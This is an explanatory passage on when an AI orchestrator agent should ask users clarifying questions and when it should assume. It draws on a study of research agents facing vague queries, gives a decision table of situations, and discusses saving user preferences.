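Research agents behaved similarly in the study by Wen and colleagues. When a query lacked important information, the three agents most often gave no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four kinds of vague query, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that gave no sign of noticing a gap. The agents may have noticed only the most serious gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong, so this doesn't show that stating an assumption made the reports worse. Still,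 the result suggests that an agent that recognises a serious gap should often ask about it.

These variations on the sales example show that whether to ask depends on the situation as well as the words of the request.

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A short text answer is possible and the user is present | Assume text and offer other types | An unwanted answer takes seconds to read |
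| The orchestrator is about to build a long slide deck that the user never mentioned | Ask | An unwanted deck wastes minutes |
| The report runs overnight with nobody available to reply | Assume the format used last time | Waiting for a reply would leave the work undone |
| The orchestrator will email the result to clients | Ask | The user cannot take it back |

An orchestrator can sometimes ask a question without stopping work. OpenAI describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask the user a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. For the sales request, the orchestrator could fetch and check the figures while the user decides between text, a chart and slides. This reduces the wait, though the user still has to read the question and reply.

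The orchestrator can also save the user's reply, since Hearst and Tory's participants were fairly consistent in choosing text or a chart. If the answer holds for the next 20 requests of the same kind, a 10-second question adds about half a second per request. Asking once can then be worthwhile even if guessing text would be better for a single request. The saved choice should be easy to change, because someone who usually wants text may need slides before a board meeting.
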